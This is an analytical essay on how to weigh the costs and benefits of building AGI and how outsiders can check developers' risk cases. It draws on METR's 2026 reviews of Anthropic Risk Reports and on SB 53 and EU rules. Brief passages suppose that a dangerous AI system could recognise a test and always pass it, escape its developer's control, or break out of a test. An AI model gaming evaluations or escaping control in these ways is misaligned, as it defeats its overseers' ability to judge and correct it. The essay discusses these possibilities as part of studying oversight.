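Partial catastrophes favour waiting, but only slightly if research reduces their risk as quickly as it reduces the risk of extinction. Misrule matters far more and could favour either plan. Governments might use ten years to agree on limits to the power that AI gives its owners, but Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

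Being able to reverse course favours building now if people already know how to shut down a failing system and recover, but it favours waiting if they would learn how only during the wait.

Lost work barely affects the comparison. If a fifth of people found life 10% worse for 20 years, the average loss would be 0.4 life-years, almost the same under either plan. This mostly shows that average life-years are a poor measure of unemployment, which could be devastating for those who lose their jobs. Ten years of preparation would probably help them, so counting lost work properly would favour waiting, though counting the higher incomes that AGI might bring would favour building now.

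The wait could also fail to make AGI safer. McAleese and Bostrom both mention a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps growing during a pause and AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. If the overhang kept the risk at 10% after ten years, waiting would give only 1,169 years.

### The value of finding out first

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AGI safer, because people may learn whether it is safe before making an irreversible decision. Economists call the gain from this learning quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice. There is no such gain if people learn nothing while they wait.

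Suppose the 10% risk is an average of two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the planned system carries a 2% risk and a 10% chance that it carries an 82% risk. A one-year test reveals which, without making the system safer. If the risk is 2%, developers launch after the test. If it is 82%, they work on the system until the tenth year, when the risk has fallen by 60% to 32.8%. In the 1,400-year case, this gives

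0.90 × 1,362 + 0.10 × 875 = 1,313 years,

where 1,362 and 875 are the life-years expected from the two launches, after allowing for deaths in the meantime. The plan is 53 years better than building now, a gain nearly four times the gap between building now and the fixed ten-year wait.

An imperfect test would still help. If each system fails the test with a probability equal to its risk, so that the dangerous one fails 82% of the time and the safer one 2%, the same plan gives 1,301 years. Bostrom uses a similar test in a more complex model, with seven equally likely levels of initial risk and a new test each time research cuts the remaining risk by another 20%. Testing increases expected wellbeing in that model too, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch. The percentage gains are small, which Bostrom says is partly because the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

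Economists disagree about how people would learn of the danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that the danger becomes clearer with time, however widely people use the technology, and that some industries can't abandon the technology after adopting it. Under these assumptions, gradual adoption is best, and a technology that brings faster growth should often spread more slowly, because its capacity for harm also grows faster. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology, which favours faster adoption if they can stop using it.

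An example with Gans's model shows how much depends on being able to stop. Suppose using a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the technology is worth using if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals the truth and people can then stop, the limit rises to 39%. If they can't stop, full use from the start is best only when the chance is below 15%. (The 39% follows from Gans's expression for expected welfare, although the draft's final formula has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus.)

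Gans was writing mainly about existing AI. Extinction is irreversible, so the useful information about AGI has to come from tests that can fail without killing everyone.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator can require a trial with a limited number of users before deciding whether to allow a wider release. They compare this to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, the harm to society grows with the number of users, so a small trial carries a small risk. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but a system that could escape its developer's control might be dangerous before it had any users.

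The value of a test also depends on the developer acting on the result. If the dangerous system can recognise the test and always pass it, or if the developer would launch even after a failure, the year of testing provides no useful information and people lose about nine life-years each.

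## Letting outsiders check the case

Anyone can repeat a calculation like that one, but only someone with access to the developer's records can tell whether it reported the inputs honestly. METR's 2026 reviews of three sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best evidence of what such access achieves.

### A conclusion that outran its evidence

In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, mainly from its survey of 16 staff, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which also saw some non-public material, concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

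The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of all staff disagreed. METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

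METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. Someone who read only METR's verdict would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic had argued poorly for a believable conclusion.

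Anthropic was expected to revise its public report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the changes but advised people to read the first review. That was wise, because a developer could otherwise fix a weak argument and make it seem to have always been sound. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, there were no specific redactions to judge. But the argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review the decision to omit it.

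### A review the company could have vetoed

Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review of the August report's misalignment section "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, and its comments led to minor changes to the review that did not change its conclusions.

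A company's right to veto reviews makes the published ones less credible even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether other reviews were blocked. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three worst, the public sees only seven favourable ones. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto, so readers at least know to allow for this possibility.

### A speed-up of 1.97

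Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR's November work shows how much access matters. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 METR saw internal training records and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

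The work concerned the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is if progress doubles its earlier rate, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. One year would then bring two years' worth of progress, so if hardware and better methods together normally gave a ninefold gain each year, they would now give an 81-fold gain.

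In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought the true speed-up was probably lower than that estimate, but found it plausible that the speed-up had already passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

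METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. No outsider could have discovered this from the public report, because the public sentence was defensible as written and the doubt appeared only in the private version.

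A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much harder for readers to check. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The public could examine the analysis of benchmark scores, but its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

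Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but said they were commercially necessary. Around the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended its share-offering filing to say it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. The review may have hastened that statement, but the timing alone can't prove that it did.

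METR published its finding 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was by then progressing at twice its old rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. A review that takes this long can still correct the record, but it comes too late to inform decisions the company made in the meantime.

### The benefits that nobody reviewed

Two of the three reviews covered automated research, and the third covered misalignment. None assessed Anthropic's claim that the benefits of its work justify the risks.

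Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't list the verdict on benefits among the topics for a full outside review. The reviewer must address whether the report gives enough information to assess the risks, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims, and how to reduce the risks further. They must also assess the redactions. A reviewer could dispute the verdict on benefits as a key claim, but could also ignore it and still cover every topic.

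The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but it had not done so for the August report when thezvi wrote about it.

Partial reviews can miss serious mistakes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. METR's three reviews didn't cover that threat. A reviewer who examined it with access to the system's logs might have noticed the gap sooner.

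Anthropic would need different reviewers for the benefits. It wants reviewers who have experience testing AI for dangerous abilities, which qualifies them to judge sabotage but not whether a clinic's dashboard saved lives. A health economist could assess the clinic, and a specialist in regulation could assess whether Anthropic's example had changed other companies' behaviour. The policy allows different people to review different sections, so Anthropic could add these reviewers without redesigning the process.

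### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or protect someone's privacy. Instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret. Training methods are a harder case, because publishing them would cost the company money and might speed up its rivals, which Anthropic itself considers a danger to the public. That overlap makes it easy to defend almost any commercial secret as a safety measure.

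A developer can partly solve this by showing the evidence to reviewers it trusts to keep it secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. But attackers also go after reviewers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so it should examine the most sensitive files on the developer's premises.

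The public also needs to know what the company removed. In November METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers can trust a report with that assurance more than one whose main evidence is hidden.

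Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, and the science is too young for outsiders to accept a reviewer's judgement on trust. Publishing evidence would also let competitors copy good safety practices and let other scientists see which reviewers are competent. This is the best argument against relying on cleared reviewers alone. But developers still have a right to redact, and METR's November study fell well short of Cotra's standard.

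Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggested that Congress should go further and subpoena the full version. Legislators could then question the company about it in private. A less confrontational remedy would be to put an expiry date on every commercial redaction. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and the company could then publish the redacted evidence unless a reviewer agreed that releasing it would still be dangerous.

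### Optimism and self-interest

People who want to build something tend to underestimate its cost. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, and should have improved with experience, so Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters had misrepresented the costs to win approval.

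Other explanations are possible. Governments choose the projects that look cheapest, and those will include many whose costs somebody underestimated in good faith. But AI developers face a similar selection effect. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build mostly don't start companies to build it, so founders' estimates of the danger would be too low on average even if all of them were sincere.

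Errors in a developer's favour also compound. Suppose the chemical company reports a benefit of $100 million and a 2.5% chance of an explosion. The break-even probability is then 5%, so the plant passes. If the true benefit is $80 million and the true chance is 5%, the break-even probability is 4% and the plant fails. Neither error would look outrageous to a reviewer who examined it alone.

The usual way to correct a forecast is to adjust it for the errors in similar past ones. There are no past AGI projects to compare with, but readers can use the developer's own earlier forecasts. Between February and August, Anthropic raised three of its four risk ratings and lowered none. Two reports are too few to prove a bias, but if the next several revisions are also upward, readers should assume that the current ratings are too low.

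A developer can also pay a second team to argue against the project. Anthropic already asks staff to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report before its executives approve it, but those staff work for the company whose plans they are criticising. A better arrangement would give an outside team the same records, a fixed fee whatever the developer decides, and the right to publish its own estimate. A bonus for each mistake found would encourage quibbling, so any bonus should be only for errors large enough to change the verdict. Paid critics may also exaggerate, so their estimate should appear beside the developer's rather than replace it.

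The contents list of Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI system can easily catch contradictions in a long document, but Claude can't be the independent critic here, because the assessment is largely about whether people can trust Claude.

### Reviewers who need the company

METR says on its home page that AI companies have given it access to their systems and free tokens for using their models. METR needs this access for its most valuable work, and a displeased company could offer the access to a friendlier evaluator instead. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies, but this advice doesn't cover teams that depend on them heavily but not entirely.

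METR generally agreed with Anthropic's ratings in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with one disagreement, and in a March 2026 review of another sabotage report, for which METR (2026) saw non-public evidence. It generally agreed again in May and November. We would expect this pattern if the ratings were right, but also if METR were reluctant to offend. METR's harsh comments on the staff survey are good evidence that it was not. Deliberate deception is a separate problem, and METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

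The remedy is to stop the company from choosing its own reviewer. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring the trust to approve reviewers for a full review. A regulator could go further by assigning reviewers from an approved list and paying them from a levy on all developers. The access agreement should last several years, so a company can't end it after one unfavorable report. The reviewer should also be free to publish a list of the requests the company declined.

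### The legal danger of an honest number

A developer's lawyers would probably advise against publishing an estimated 8% chance of catastrophe. If one of its models later caused a smaller disaster, the injured people could cite the figure as proof that the company knew its work was dangerous and carried on.

Ford's experience shows why they would worry. In 1973 the company sent American regulators a calculation about preventing fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. It valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, added injuries and burnt vehicles to reach $49.5 million, and compared this with the $137 million it would cost to modify 12.5 million vehicles. Agencies do the same kind of arithmetic in every regulatory impact analysis. But the document became notorious as proof of Ford's callousness over fires in the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions, which the calculation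 did not cover.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave about 500 jury-eligible adults descriptions of lawsuits against companies. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed costs against lives. They also made larger awards when the company had placed a higher value on each life, apparently because that gave them a bigger number to start from. A company aware of this research might reasonably decide never to write such a calculation down.

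A published cost-benefit case could help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the risks, but this danger is easy to overstate. Anthropic has already warned investors of existential risk, and its chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so a plaintiff could show the company's knowledge without such a case. Publishing an unduly low risk estimate also carries legal risks. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

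Legislators could reduce the danger by barring plaintiffs from using a good-faith risk estimate as proof of fault. American federal courts already have a similar rule that stops plaintiffs from using a company's repairs to prove that it was negligent before it made them. Without that rule, companies would have a reason to leave hazards unrepaired. The protection should cover only the estimate, and the company should remain fully liable for going ahead when its own figures showed that it shouldn't.

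### Disagreements that evidence can't end

Reviewers can check whether a developer applied its stated values consistently and whether the verdict depends on them, but even full access to the developer's documents would not tell them how much weight it should give to future generations. In Jones's model, for example, with no health gains and 10% growth, a project with an 8% risk passes if η is 1.01 and fails if it is 2. By reporting this, a reviewer can show the public what the disagreement is about without having to decide which value is right.

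Reviewers should also watch for values that change between cases. A developer that counts only living people when it defends a fast launch, but counts future generations when it defends its safety budget, is choosing its ethics to suit the conclusion. A citizens' panel or a legislature could choose one set of values for every developer to use alongside its own. This would allow comparisons between companies, though it wouldn't make the chosen values correct.

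### A procedure that could work

A developer could combine these remedies in the following timetable for a large training run. The 12 weeks are roughly how long METR had access in the autumn.

| When | What the developer does | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks before training | Registers its alternatives, values, risk range, break-even probability and reversal condition | An independent body stores a dated copy; reviewers and the opposing team receive the evidence |
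| Two weeks before training | Publishes the spreadsheet and a list of redactions | Reviewers and dissenters publish their own estimates |
| Before release | Updates the figures and marks every change | Reviewers say whether the reversal condition has been met |
| Every six months | Renews the case or lets it lapse | Forecasters score the predictions that have come due |

Medical research suggests that registering assumptions in advance can make a large difference. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcomes in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, two did. Other things changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still,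 researchers who have registered a main outcome can't quietly switch to a more flattering one, and the same would be true of a developer that had registered its discount rate.

The spreadsheet can include secret inputs. The developer would show a range in place of each hidden number, and a reviewer would certify that the true figure lies inside it. Readers could then try both ends of the range. If the verdict stays the same, the hidden number doesn't affect the decision. If it changes, the developer has to reveal more or admit that the public can't check its conclusion.

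Forecasters could score the short-term predictions with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a company gives each of ten kinds of accident a 5% chance, a dissenter gives each 30%, and three of them happen. The company scores 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%, and the dissenter scores 0.21. If none had happened, the company would have scored 0.0025 and the dissenter 0.09. Ten events are too few to show much about who forecasts better, especially if the accidents have a common cause, but the record would grow with each report.

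A reversal condition has to allow for measurement error. Anthropic's threshold was a factor of two, and an estimate of 1.97 let it say "not yet", although the chance that the true figure was above two might have been nearly half. A better condition would stop training if independent reviewers think there is more than a one-in-four chance that progress has doubled. The reviewers would make that judgement because the developer has a strong interest in a result just below the threshold.

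The renewal date prevents an old case from covering new systems. Anthropic already publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it doesn't have to stop anything it is doing if a report is late or unconvincing. Under this timetable, a developer without a current case would not start a new training run. It would also have to revise its case early after certain events, such as a model breaking out of a test. But a developer could abandon the procedure when it became inconvenient. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate.

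### What the law asks for

SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law doesn't require them to show that a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic's policy mentions SB 53 only in a footnote, which says the company handles the law's requirements in separate documents.

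The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a reversal condition. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks from a model are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators. But developers judge the risks against criteria they set themselves, and the code doesn't require them to weigh those risks against benefits. They send most of their reasoning to the AI Office rather than publishing it.

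By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies. Those powers would solve much of the access problem, but none of the main provisions Transformer described would require a developer to weigh benefits against risks.

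Safety laws have good reason to leave benefits out. If a developer could offset danger with promised cures, it would have an incentive to promise more, and a regulator would find those promises even harder to check than the risks. Britain's radiation rules avoid this problem by requiring an activity that has been found justified to meet separate safety requirements too, however large its benefits. A law on AGI could likewise require a developer to make the cost-benefit case before building, in addition to meeting the limit on risk.
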